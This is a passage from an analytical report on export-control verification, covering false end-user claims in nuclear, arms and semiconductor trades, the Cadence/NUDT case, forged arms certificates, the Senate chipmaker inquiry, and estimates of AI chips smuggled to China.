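The fluorine order is harder to judge. The 45 cylinders held 2.2 kilograms each, or 99 kilograms in all. The last step of making uranium hexafluoride takes 38 kilograms of fluorine for every 238 kilograms of uranium, so the order was enough for about 620 kilograms of uranium. That is roughly a tenth of the natural uranium needed for one bomb. The quantity seems large for testing plastic containers and small for a weapons programme, though it would suit trials of the process. A supplier that knew this chemistry would have had good reason to ask for the experimental plan.

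A specification that exactly matches a known nuclear part would be ideal evidence, but buyers often choose goods just outside the controlled specification, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) explains. It discusses a report that Iran had tried to buy 100,000 ring magnets suitable for centrifuges. No student laboratory needs that many, but a loudspeaker factory might, since loudspeakers also contain ring magnets. The quantity could therefore disprove a claim of student research but not one of loudspeaker manufacturing.

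Experts can also wrongly match a product's specifications to a military use. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence experts inferred from the diameter and thickness of some aluminium tubes that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. Iraq had no active nuclear programme, and investigators later concluded that the tubes were for artillery rockets. Common Dreams' *Are Iranian Magnets the New Aluminum Tubes?* (2013) recalls the episode as a warning about the magnets. The specification test works best for rejecting a particular civilian explanation and is much less reliable for proving a military use.

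### The customer called Central South CAD Center

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells hardware and software for designing chips. From 2002 its Chinese subsidiary supplied the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to China's Central Military Commission, under the alias Central South CAD Center, a name that suggests a civilian design office. In February 2015 BIS put NUDT on the Entity List for using American processors in its TianHe supercomputers, which officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. The subsidiary kept supplying NUDT under the alias until September 2020, through 56 sales and loans worth about $45.3 million.

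The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes signs the company could have noticed that its customer was linked to the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). The customer's address was 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, which does not exist, while 54 Deya Road is on NUDT's campus. Cadence staff addressed letters to NUDT when inviting the customer's engineers to training courses. Technicians who serviced the equipment saw where it was kept, and one called the site a "military based campus".

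In August 2016, while complaining about lost business, a Cadence vice president told a colleague that the customer was the chip designer for TianHe, the project for which BIS had listed the university 18 months earlier. The vice president later approved two of the transactions.

Cadence's finance staff also came close to discovering the truth when they tried to check the customer's credit because it was paying late. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing" about the customer online in English, that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese, and that at least two credit databases did not list it. Cadence decided to rely on the customer's payment history and exported another $15.6 million worth of goods. An organisation that designs chips for one of the world's fastest supercomputers should have left some public trace, but the finance staff were only trying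 to establish whether the customer would pay.

Cadence had also asked the customer in January 2019 for a letter of assurance that no prohibited user or use was involved. Exports continued for another 20 months. They stopped after a change in the rules on military users led Cadence's American lawyers to look more closely and find the customer's links to NUDT. Even then, Cadence transferred software and designs to a related company, Phytium, which one employee called "the same customer".

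The Department of Justice's criminal charge in *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* states that some of the subsidiary's employees concealed the real user from Cadence's compliance staff, so the supplier was not simply deceived. Some also earned commissions on their sales. Cadence agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc.* (2025). That is about three times the value of the exports.

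A map search for the address would have exposed the problem at almost no cost. Site visits are a more expensive check, and technicians had already made many of them, but their job was to repair the equipment.

### Hydrophones and microwave chips

Two other prosecutions involved suppliers that had less chance of identifying the real user. Shuren Qin, who ran a marine equipment company, exported at least 60 hydrophones to Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an in 2015 and 2016. Hydrophones are underwater microphones that can record whales or help detect submarines. The university was on the Entity List and works on underwater drones for the Chinese military.

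Qin hid the university's involvement from the American supplier and caused the export filings to contain false end-user information. He pleaded guilty in 2021 and received a two-year prison sentence. Sixty hydrophones could serve either a large civilian survey or a military project, so the supplier could not have judged the order by quantity alone. It would have had to ask for the research plan and confirm it with the institution named in the paperwork.

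Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer in Los Angeles, wanted custom microwave chips of a kind used in radar and missiles. An associate, Kiet Ahn Mai, approached an American manufacturer as a domestic customer and said the chips would be used only in the United States. Shih sent them to a company in Chengdu, China. Mai pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Shih in 2019. The court later sentenced him to 63 months in prison.

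The manufacturer had the designs, so it knew exactly what the chips could do, but the designs did not help it find out where the chips would go. A chip's specification can contradict a claim about its use, but it contains no information about who will use the chip or in which country.

### AI servers fit almost any research project

The telexes include one order that resembles a server purchase. Shahmoradi bought, or tried to buy, a minicomputer from the American company Digital Equipment in the name of Amir Kabir University, also in Tehran. Albright and Brannan report that the Physics Research Center was probably the real buyer. An engineering department could use such a computer for many purposes, so a supplier could not have checked the order against a curriculum, as it could have with a set of magnets.

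AI servers present the same difficulty. The same eight-chip machine can analyse medical scans, model proteins, train a language model or run a military simulation. The supplier can still compare the size of the order with the declared project, using a rough formula:

days of work = C ÷ (n × r × u × 86,400)

C is the number of arithmetic operations the project needs, n is the number of chips, r is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and u is the share of that speed the work achieves. A day has 86,400 seconds.

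Suppose a university orders 64 H100s (eight servers) to adapt a medical-imaging model, a job that needs 10²¹ operations. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would finish in about 11 hours. The researchers might have many such jobs, but the supplier should ask what the machines will do for the rest of the year. Training a language model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would need about 8.4 × 10²² operations and take the same chips 38 days, which is a believable project for a large laboratory.

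A supplier can therefore use the formula to catch a buyer that has not done the arithmetic, but a careful buyer can start with the number of chips it wants and describe a project that would need that many. The number of machines in a hospital limits how many spark gaps it can plausibly need. AI research has no such limit, since most laboratories would use more computing if they could get it.

### Chinese university tenders

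Chinese public institutions often announce their purchases, which lets outsiders see who receives restricted chips. Tender documents reported by Reuters in January 2024 showed that Harbin Institute of Technology had bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a deep-learning model, and that the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China had bought one in December 2022. Both universities were on the Entity List. A second Reuters review, in April 2024, found that ten Chinese organisations, including universities and a provincial earthquake agency, had obtained restricted chips inside servers made by Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte. C4ADS later found similar buyers in procurement documents.

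These records do not show that the universities lied about their research. Harbin probably did train a deep-learning model, and an earthquake agency has obvious uses for fast computers. The sellers in the Reuters tenders were little-known Chinese firms, not Nvidia or its authorised distributors. Some of their stock may have entered China before the controls began. If anyone made a false claim to an American supplier, it was probably an intermediary several sales earlier, and that claim may have concerned a different customer in a different country.

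A supplier that focused on whether the research was real could therefore approve a barred buyer whose project was genuine. The declared purpose matters more under the January 2026 rule for H200s, which excludes military use. A mention of "deep learning" in a tender doesn't show whether the intended use is military.

### Evidence that a supplier can check

Because the hardware has so many uses, the supplier has to examine the people, money and site. The table applies these checks to the two best-documented cases and to a new order for AI servers.

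| Evidence | Orders in Sharif's name | Central South CAD Center | A university ordering AI servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | A real professor handled them | Real engineers, some with NUDT email addresses | Call the named researcher through the university's switchboard |
| Publications | A credible physics department | No public trace found | Look for earlier work that needed similar computing |
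| Money | A bank sent payment questions to the Physics Research Center | Late payments and no published accounts | Find the grant or budget, and match it to the payer |
| Site | A courier could not find the professor there | The address did not exist | Confirm the room, power and cooling with the facilities office |

Staff and publications were the weakest evidence in the Sharif case because the buyer relied on a real university's reputation. Checking publications would have worked well for Central South CAD Center, which was an invented name. It is less useful for judging a new research group, which may have published little because it has not yet had the computers.

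Funding is harder to fake because many governments publish the research grants they award. A supplier can often confirm that a project exists and has enough money for the order without relying on the buyer's documents. At the price in the Earthmade case, eight servers would cost about $2.3 million. A grant of $200,000 would not prove that the order was false, but the other $2.1 million would need an explanation. Company funding and gifts may leave no public record.

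The site check is also fairly strong. Eight H100 servers need about 80 kilowatts, so a university's facilities staff would know about the installation, and they have little reason to lie for one professor. The check would work well against someone using the university's name without permission.

None of these checks would stop a military university that ordered under its own name and claimed a civilian project. NUDT, for example, has staff, publications, money and a supercomputing centre. A civilian university could also pass them all and then give a defence institute an account on its machines, which only the login records would reveal.

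### Honest researchers who lose access

The simplest response to a university under suspicion is to refuse all its orders. According to Stein, a senior German export control official told the journalist Mark Hibbs in December 1993 that any transfer to Sharif would be "categorically blocked". If Iran's explanations were even partly true, this policy also denied equipment to students and teachers who had nothing to do with a weapons programme.

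Such a ban can become less useful over time. Albright and Brannan report that the Physics Research Center used Sharif's name less after news reports exposed it in 1993. Suppose 100 orders a year came in a university's name and 20 were false. A ban would stop those 20 and refuse 80 honest ones. If most of the false buyers then switched to another name, leaving 2, the ban would still refuse 80 honest orders. With the success rates assumed earlier for site visits, checking all 100 original orders would stop 18 of the 20 false ones and refuse only 4 honest ones. A visit would cost too much to justify for a box of student magnets, but not for a $280,000 server.

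Some institutions combine civilian and military work. Iran Watch's *Sharif University of Technology* describes the university as supporting Iran's armed forces and missile programme. A supplier cannot easily tell whether the university's astronomers or its missile engineers will use the hardware, particularly if they share a computer. Governments may reasonably decide to restrict the whole institution, but the astronomers then lose work or have it delayed. Such researchers rarely appear in public records, because a request that a supplier ignores leads to no court case and often receives no explanation.

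Judging by nationality is harder to defend. Most Chinese and Iranian researchers abroad work for ordinary universities, and their origin is almost no evidence of what a particular order is for. Investigators can make serious mistakes even when they look at technical evidence. In May 2015 the FBI arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a Chinese-born American physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, over designs sent to colleagues in China. Prosecutors believed the designs showed a pocket heater, a company's confidential device. They dropped the charges four months later, after other physicists, including an inventor of the device, explained that the designs showed something else.

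A supplier can limit the harm by asking every research buyer for the same evidence and accepting alternatives when one kind is missing. For example, a new professor without publications could provide a letter from the grant agency, which the supplier could confirm with the agency. If doubts remain, the supplier can apply for a licence instead of refusing the sale. The researcher may wait months for a decision, which can take up a large part of a two-year grant, but an official with access to the government's information will consider the case.

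## Forged and misused end-user certificates in the arms trade

The guarantee that Ali Akbar Salehi signed for Sharif University's supplier depended on the university's honesty alone. Arms exporters usually also need an end-user certificate issued or endorsed by the buying country's government, so anyone who doubts a certificate can check with that government. Traffickers have still used these certificates to obtain weapons for decades, sometimes because nobody checked and sometimes because officials in the buying country were part of the scheme.

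### How the certificate works

A company that wants to export rifles applies to its own government for a licence and attaches the buyer's end-user certificate. *Who's Buying?* (2008), a study by the Geneva research group Small Arms Survey, explains that the certificate normally lists the weapons, the destination, the end user and the end use. The end user promises not to use the weapons for anything else, and often not to pass them to another country without the exporting government's consent. Unless the sales contract contains the same promises, the exporting government can usually do little about a breach except refuse later licences.

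Licensing officers in the exporting country are responsible for verifying the certificate, often through their embassy in the buyer's country. Sweden also tries to prevent forgery by printing its own forms on banknote paper, according to *End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths, 2010). The exporter's customer completes the form, and a signed copy goes back to the licensing authority through the Swedish embassy.

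A private gun dealer usually has to supply two documents. The dealer signs its own end-user statement, as a buyer of AI servers does. Its government issues an international import certificate to confirm that it knows about the purchase and does not object, but makes no promise about where the weapons will go later. The OSCE, a European security organisation, recommends that the receiving government also validate the dealer's statement, or that the exporter obtain another official authorisation such as an import licence.

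Customs officers in the buyer's country can issue a delivery verification certificate to confirm that the goods arrived. This can reveal that a shipment disappeared on the way, but not that the buyer resold it after delivery.

### Forged certificates from Guinea

Pecos, a company registered in Guinea, presented itself as an arms buyer for the Guinean defence ministry. A UN panel concluded that it was a front company and had supplied false certificates for several deals that armed Liberia despite a UN embargo. Human Rights Watch's *Case Study 1* reconstructs one of these deals. The Kyrgyz defence ministry sold Pecos two Mi-24 combat helicopters, and a partner in the company supplied a forged certificate naming Guinea as the end user.

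The helicopters went to a state-owned company in Slovakia for repair. One left in August 2000, and the UN panel strongly suspected that it ended up in Liberia. Slovak customs stopped the second in February 2001, after a tip that apparently came from British intelligence. In August 2001, a Namibian military attaché and another Pecos partner, who denies wrongdoing, brought the repair company a new certificate. It named Namibia as the helicopter's owner and misspelt Pecos as "Pacos". The company did not check the certificate before applying for an export licence, which it did not get.

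A call to Namibia might not have settled whether the certificate was genuine. Namibian authorities told the UN panel that it was a forgery, but a senior Slovak official told Human Rights Watch that Namibia's defence ministry had asked for the helicopter through high-level contacts. A licensing officer therefore has to know which office can confirm a certificate, and contact that office directly.

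The repair company said it had no means of checking such papers and relied on the government to do so. Slovak defence officials had introduced the company to the customer, and it took their recommendation as sufficient. Customs fined the company about $41,400 for failing to check who would receive the second helicopter, and the company challenged the decision.

The Small Arms Survey argues that a phone call to the supposed issuer will catch any forgery, but a Polish officer once approved a sale to the "People's Democratic Republic of Yemen" two years after that country had ceased to exist. In the summer of 2002, traffickers flew more than 200 tons of Yugoslav weapons to Liberia on false Nigerian papers, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Says Liberia Illegally Importing Arms*. The seller said it had considered the deals legal. UN investigators responded by calling for a standard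 certificate that would include the licence number and the brokers' contact details (UN News, 2002). This would make incomplete certificates easier to spot, but a forger could still supply all the required details.

### Certificates bought from officials

A trafficker can also pay someone in the right ministry for a genuine signature. The Small Arms Survey cites prices of $200 for a Rwandan certificate and $2,000 for one from Chad. The Rwandan certificate, acquired in 2003, was on defence ministry letterhead but left the date, supplier and weapons blank, so its owner could copy it and use it for several orders. At these prices, the official will not vouch for the certificate if an exporting government calls. Some officials will vouch for it for a much higher fee, sometimes a percentage of the deal, but the Survey says such cases are much rarer.

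The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) charges four men with conspiring to arm a Mexican drug cartel. It alleges that Peter Mirchev, a Bulgarian arms trafficker, recruited a Kenyan who worked with a Ugandan and a Tanzanian to corruptly obtain a Tanzanian end-user certificate. The certificate covered 50 AK-47 rifles "for the Sole use of" the Tanzanian military. The Kenyan allegedly received about $35,000 for the certificate, almost as much as the roughly $38,000 a Bulgarian manufacturer received for the rifles.

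A bribe of that size would add only about 0.02% to the cost of a $170 million server order. But the Ugandan defendant allegedly offered to obtain certificates for future arms deals at a 2% commission, which would be $3.4 million on the server order.

After the rifles were seized, the Kenyan allegedly obtained a delivery document in which the Tanzanian defence ministry confirmed receiving them. An exporting government gains little by requiring a delivery document as well as an end-user certificate if the same corrupt contacts can supply both. Prosecutors do not say whether anyone in Bulgaria asked Tanzania to confirm the original certificate. The charges are unproved, and the Tanzanian defendant arrived in the United States in July 2025 to face trial, according to The Citizen's *Tanzanian extradited to US over $58m Mexican cartel arms plot*.

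### Genuine certificates followed by diversion

In March 1999, 68 tons of Ukrainian weapons arrived in Burkina Faso. Ukraine had licensed the sale after receiving a certificate from Burkina Faso's defence ministry that named the ministry as the only user. The head of the presidential guard had signed it. Investigators for the United Nations (2000) found that most of the weapons went on within days to Liberia, which was arming rebels in Sierra Leone. Burkina Faso denied re-exporting the weapons and showed the investigators some weapons that it said came from the shipment.

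Ukraine seems to have taken more care the following year. In July 2000 it approved the export of about five million cartridges to Côte d'Ivoire, whose head of state, General Robert Guéï, had signed the certificate. Human Rights Watch's *No Questions Asked* (2001) reports that Ukraine said it had taken steps to authenticate the certificate and had sent a representative with the flight. Most of the ammunition still went to Liberia because Guéï was part of the scheme, so asking him to confirm the certificate would not have exposed the lie.

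A case from Bosnia is closer to the AI trade because the buyer was private. In early 2005 the Bosnian authorities received a private end-user statement and a Swiss import certificate for 30,000 assault rifles and other weapons. Bromley and Griffiths report that only 4,272 of the rifles, or 14%, went to Switzerland. Most of the weapons exported under the certificate went to Iraqi government forces. The Swiss government had authorised the import, but its customs officers could not inspect rifles that were sent elsewhere. The broker was supposed to tell the Swiss authorities if the certificate went unused, but cancelled it only after the shipments to Iraq and the legal deadline. The broker says someone else used the papers without permission. The two governments could have found the discrepancy by comparing Bosnia's record of rifles exported with Switzerland's record of rifles received.

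Weapons can also be diverted when nobody has lied. Between 2005 and 2011 Bulgaria legally sold machine guns and rockets to Iraq, and Islamic State captured most of them when it took Mosul in 2014. Camello (2020) cites this case from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons found in war zones and has documented more than 11,093 cases of diversion in 23 countries since 2011. Some of those cases, like this one, do not involve a false certificate, so the total doesn't show how often certificates are false.

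### How often governments check

The Small Arms Survey could not establish how often the ten leading small-arms exporting countries verified certificates before approving a sale, because those countries published almost nothing about it. Belgium and Italy required proof of delivery for every export, and five other countries could ask for it. Only the United States and Britain reported monitoring weapons after delivery, and Britain monitored them very selectively.

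The United States made 613 end-use checks on commercial arms exports in fiscal 2006, some of them before a licence was issued. The checks covered slightly under 1% of licence applications and other export requests. Of the 489 cases it closed that year, 94, or 19%, had an unfavourable result. Officials concentrate on suspicious cases, so the rate among unchecked requests was probably much lower. But even if it was only a tenth as high, checking those requests would have produced about 1,150 more unfavourable results, 12 times as many as the actual checks did.

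Later studies mostly discuss how to improve the system. *A Menu of Options to Enhance the Common Understanding* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), links diversion to differences between national control systems. The institute has proposed ways to align them, though the Small Arms Survey thought it unrealistic to expect every government to use the same documents. Bromley and Griffiths wanted governments to exchange sample certificates and the contact details of the officials who issue them. By September 2009, 47 of the OSCE's 56 members had shared samples. These help an officer recognise a forgery, but not a genuine certificate that someone bought.

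The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2022) reviewed UN panels' findings on five arms embargoes and recommended better marking, record-keeping and tracing of the weapons themselves. In *The Arms Trade Treaty Preventing Diversion Through End-Use and End-User Controls*, Domit, Stohl and colleagues (2025) still see "underutilized potential" in end-use controls. Neither study reports how often governments authenticate end-user certificates.

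### End-user statements for AI servers

Most buyers of AI servers are private companies, and usually no government vouches for their end-user statements. If the seller calls to verify a statement, the buyer will confirm that it signed it. Tommy Shad English's certifications for the Thai orders were allegedly false but not forged, so requiring banknote paper or a standard form would have made no difference.

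A call is more useful when the buyer names another company as the end user. The table compares a call to that company with a call to a government about an arms certificate.

| Arms case | Would a call to the issuing government expose it? | Nearest equivalent for AI servers | Would a call to the named end user expose it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forged Guinean certificate | Yes, if the caller reached the right office | A buyer uses a real company's name without permission | Yes |
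| Blank Rwandan certificate | Yes; the official would not vouch for it | An employee signs without the company's approval | Probably, if someone else answers |
| Ammunition for Côte d'Ivoire | No; the head of state was involved | The named company takes part in the scheme | No |
| Bulgarian weapons captured in Iraq | No; the certificate was true | An honest owner later loses the servers | No |

The third row describes the most serious problem for AI hardware. An arms trafficker has to corrupt or persuade a government official to get a state to confirm a false claim, whereas an AI hardware smuggler can set up a company and confirm the claim when the supplier calls.

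### Countersignature by host governments

The government of the country where the servers will run could countersign the buyer's statement, much as the OSCE recommends for private arms buyers. Officials in Malaysia, for example, could confirm that a company and its data centre exist, using tax records, building permits and information from the electricity supplier. A seller in California would struggle to obtain most of this evidence. BIS could require the countersignature with licence applications under the November 2026 rule.

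It is unclear whether Malaysia, Singapore or any other host government countersigns end-user statements for AI chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship American AI chips. The permit controls chips leaving the country, so it is not a government assurance about the company that buys them.

Countersignature by a foreign government would work best against a buyer that invented an end user or had no data centre. It could not have stopped Hao Global's first order, a domestic American sale, because there was no foreign government to ask. It might also have failed in the Supermicro case, because if Company-1 was OBON, as Bloomberg's sources say, Thai officials could have signed in good faith.

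Host governments may also have little reason to be strict. A defence ministry that buys rifles for its own soldiers wants them to arrive, but a government hoping to attract data centres may not mind if a private company sends some of its servers to China. The exporting country can give host governments a reason to prevent this by restricting later exports. Under Germany's guidelines, for instance, officials should refuse exports of war weapons to states that broke earlier promises until the risk of diversion is gone. BIS could slow down licences for a country if servers its government had countersigned for went missing, though this would also delay honest buyers there.

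The wording of the countersignature would also matter. If the host government confirmed only that it did not object to the import, it would promise no more than Switzerland did for the Bosnian rifles. A better version would name the data centre and commit the host's customs service to reporting the servers' arrival directly to BIS, which could compare the report with the exporter's filing. BIS would then know whether a shipment reached Malaysia, but not what happened to it afterwards.

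## Compliance reviews and estimates of how many chips leak

The cases so far concern single orders and single buyers. Judging a whole company is harder because an investigator needs its internal procedures, its sales figures and some evidence of where the goods ended up. US Senate staff obtained all of this for four American chipmakers whose products were repeatedly found in Russian missiles and drones.

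### The Senate inquiry into four chipmakers

*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024) describes a year-long investigation of AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff read thousands of pages of documents, compared each compliance programme with BIS's advice, and collected export figures for Russia and ten other places that Russian buyers were known or suspected to use.

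Most of the parts in question are cheap and sell in large numbers. Elina Ribakova of the Kyiv School of Economics testified that Russia imported $8.8 billion of high-priority goods between January and October 2023, in more than 800,000 transactions. The average transaction was about $11,000, and sellers don't visit a customer's site for an order of that size.

In early 2024 BIS in effect tested the companies' screening. It gave each company customs data and asked it to look for the names in it among its direct customers, its distributors' customers and any later buyers it knew of. All four companies found entities that might be diverting goods to Russia and took steps to end sales to them. AMD then ran a special report in its risk-analysis software and found 11 more such entities.

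The companies could have done this earlier, because the Kyiv School of Economics had used similar data in a June 2023 report and commercial screening software also included it. Several banks contacted the school about its data after the report, but no chipmaker did. The test does not give a miss rate because the staff did not publish how many customers each company checked or how many it found. Customs data also tends to expose a buyer only after some goods have arrived, so it is more useful for stopping repeat orders than first orders.

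Texas Instruments had the weakest screening of the four. It checked customers against official lists of restricted parties and its own lists. It used risk-analysis software only when a name matched, and not in every such case. A new shell company would have passed because it wouldn't have been on any list. Two days before publication, the company told the staff that it also used data from the Trade Integrity Project, but that source had only become available that year.

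Texas Instruments also sold chips on its website without requiring the customer to name an end user. BIS once asked the company who had received the parts bought by a person suspected of supplying Russia. The company could provide only the customer's certification, a ticked box stating that the purchase was not for a military user.

### Distributors and recovered parts

All four companies told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that their direct customers were not the main source of diversion. If so, they should have been most interested in their distributors' customers. The table shows how often each company checked its distributors, and how it answered when Conflict Armament Research asked where it had sold parts found in weapons.

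| Company | Export controls in distributor audits | Response to tracing requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD | In every audit, but not every distributor each year | Useful answers after three to four months |
| Analog Devices | In every audit, but not every distributor each year | No engagement with 20 requests by March 2024 |
| Intel | No routine audits for this purpose | 31 answers, more than two-thirds of them after six months or longer |
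| Texas Instruments | No routine audits for this purpose, and none since the invasion | More than 100 requests, with no findings provided by July 2024 |

In July 2023 someone emailed a Texas Instruments investigator names of diverted parts and photographs of boxes supposedly bound for Russia. The company and its largest distributor blocked the customer involved, but Texas Instruments did not audit the distributor for similar customers. Intel's answers to tracing requests were sometimes of little use. When Conflict Armament Research asked which distributors had handled a part, Intel referred it to the public list of all Intel's authorised distributors.

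The companies offered explanations. Analog Devices said it had contacted the tracing group in July 2024, after learning that the US government trusted the group. Intel said that its commercial audits of distributors covered export compliance, but then acknowledged that some did not. AMD had not audited its own compliance department since the invasion because it had identified no specific problems there. That is a poor reason, since an audit is one of the main ways to identify problems.

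Analog Devices had done the most. After reviewing its programme, it stopped selling to brokers and resellers and set up a team to look for suspicious patterns in sales and inventory data. The team blocked $66 million of sales in fiscal 2023, about 0.5% of revenue. This is one of the few published figures for refused orders, but it does not show how many of those buyers were lying.

At a hearing that September, the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, accused manufacturers of "objectively and consciously failing" to stop Russia from benefiting from their technology (Defense One, 2024). The staff's evidence shows something less serious, that the companies were slow and incurious. Much of the criticism also concerns BIS recommendations that companies may lawfully ignore, such as auditing the whole compliance programme every year.

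The staff held up banks as a model for chipmakers. Banks have more elaborate controls, but they did poorly in the shell-company experiment by Findley, Nielson and Sharman. The staff cited TD Bank as an example of a bank punished for its failures, because it received two $37.5 million penalties in 2013. A month after the staff published their findings, TD Bank pleaded guilty over its money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

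According to Fortune (2024), a second staff report in December 2024 called the Commerce Department's efforts "inadequate" and said the department would need more funding. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that Congress has since given BIS an extra $44 million and that the administration has asked for enough staff to double the workforce on export controls.

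### Russia's imports before and after the controls

The Kyiv School of Economics used customs data to estimate Russia's spending on imported "battlefield goods". Russia spent an average of $1.04 billion a month before the 2022 sanctions. The average fell to $565 million in the first six months of sanctions, then returned to roughly its old level in the next six. From January to October 2023 it was $932 million, 10% below the pre-sanctions level.

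The quantity of goods probably fell by more than 10%, because smugglers charge extra. If Russian buyers were paying 50% more for the same parts, $932 million would buy about 40% less than Russia imported before the war. The controls may therefore have hurt Russia even though they did not stop the imports.

New routes account for much of the recovery. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites a Nikkei Asia analysis which found that shipments of American chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022. Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research told the Senate that a growing share of the American chips in downed Russian weapons dated from after the invasion of Ukraine, so old stock does not explain all of them.

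The four companies could have seen part of this shift in their own sales records. Between 2021 and 2023, the number of chips they exported rose more than 550-fold for Kazakhstan, nearly 12-fold for Armenia and 2.4-fold for Turkey. But their exports to China and Hong Kong fell each year, and researchers believe most of Russia's supply came through those two places. A few diverted shipments are harder to notice in a large market because they make up a smaller share of sales.

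Sales data for AI chips can make leakage look larger than it is. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where it sends the bill. Grunewald and Fist find it suspicious that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue, far more than the local AI industry could need, but Nvidia has said that less than 2% of its revenue that year came from products shipped there.

### The European Union's "no re-export to Russia" clause

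Since March 2024, the European Union has required companies that sell high-priority goods or certain other sensitive items outside the EU to include a contract clause that forbids re-export to Russia. The contract must provide adequate remedies for a breach, and the exporter must tell the authorities if it learns of one. Sales to close partners such as the United States and Japan are exempt.

Since December 2024, sellers of high-priority goods have also had to assess the risk that their products will reach Russia, document the assessment and adopt procedures to reduce the risk. They must make sure that foreign subsidiaries they control do the same. These requirements apply even without a red flag, unlike the duty to inquire in BIS's ordinary guidance.

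A buyer that plans to supply Russia can sign the clause as easily as it signs an end-user statement. The clause is more useful after a breach, because it gives the seller contractual grounds to stop deliveries and claim compensation. It may also make an honest distributor more careful about its own customers.

It is hard to tell whether the clause has reduced diversion, because the Kyiv figures above end five months before it took effect. The United States also threatened in December 2023 to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry, so any fall in trade during 2024 could be due to that threat rather than the clause.

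### What the largest penalties punished

The largest penalties mostly do not show which lies a company should have detected, because they concern other violations. In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling Huawei more than 7.4 million hard drives without a licence. Seagate knew that its customer was Huawei, a Chinese technology company on the Entity List, but argued that the rules did not cover its drives. BIS pointed out that the only two other makers of such drives had publicly stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate should have noticed that its competitors read the law differently, but it did not have to detect a false claim about who the buyer was.

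In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million worth of its chipmaking equipment to China. Applied Materials also didn't depend on an outsider's account of the route, because the goods went through its own Korean subsidiary. Gerut puts BIS's penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China at nearly $420 million in the year to May 2026. The Applied Materials case accounts for 60% of that, and most of the rest came from Cadence, where some employees knew who the customer was.

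These cases do help estimate F, the fine in the earlier calculation of when refusing an order pays. Applied Materials' penalty was twice the value of the goods, the maximum assumed in that calculation. Seagate's was about 27% of its $1.1 billion in sales, although BIS said it was more than twice the profit. Neither penalty shows what BIS would demand from a seller that a buyer had deceived.

### Estimates of AI chips smuggled to China

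Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), give a median estimate of about 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10% of the computing power for training AI that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

The main part of their model is a multiplication:

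chips per year = number of sellers in China × chips per seller per month × 12

Journalists had found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips, so the model uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month, give 117,000 chips a year, which is not far from the published median. The model also includes a second, less likely route, in which cloud companies buy tens of thousands of chips and send on some of them.

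The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how many chips each seller handles. The highest figure for monthly volume per seller is nearly 60 times the lowest, while the highest figure for the number of sellers is only about four times the lowest. News reports suggested an average of only about 200 chips per seller per year. At that rate, 70 sellers would handle 14,000 chips a year, a tenth of the median estimate. The estimate uses a higher average because reporters had also heard of single orders for 2,000 or more chips.

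As a separate check, they searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for banned chips or servers. Multiplying the number of listings by the average stock that some sellers claimed gives about 100,000 chips. This is weak support, as they acknowledge, because some listings are probably fake. Several brokers may also have been advertising the same chips.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a later and higher estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. In this unit, a newer and faster chip counts as more than one. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier extended the CNAS model to 2025 and estimated 452,000.

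| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI combines two estimates of how many chips leak. One is based on the resale market in China and draws heavily on CNAS's work. The other starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted, a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of those come from two disputed cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 chips the company reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Chips can be missing from such a count for innocent reasons, and Epoch AI's model allows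 for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

Epoch AI accounts for undiscovered smuggling by dividing the number of chips in known cases by an assumed detection rate. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10%, 600,000 at 25%, and 250,000 at 60%. This assumption produces most of the range. Epoch AI's central value of about 25% is a judgement influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, not a measurement of chip smuggling.

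The estimates agree fairly well but are not independent. Zakaria and Epoch AI both reuse parts of the CNAS model, and five smuggling cases appear on both sides of Epoch AI's calculation. An error in the original reporting about Chinese sellers would affect all three.

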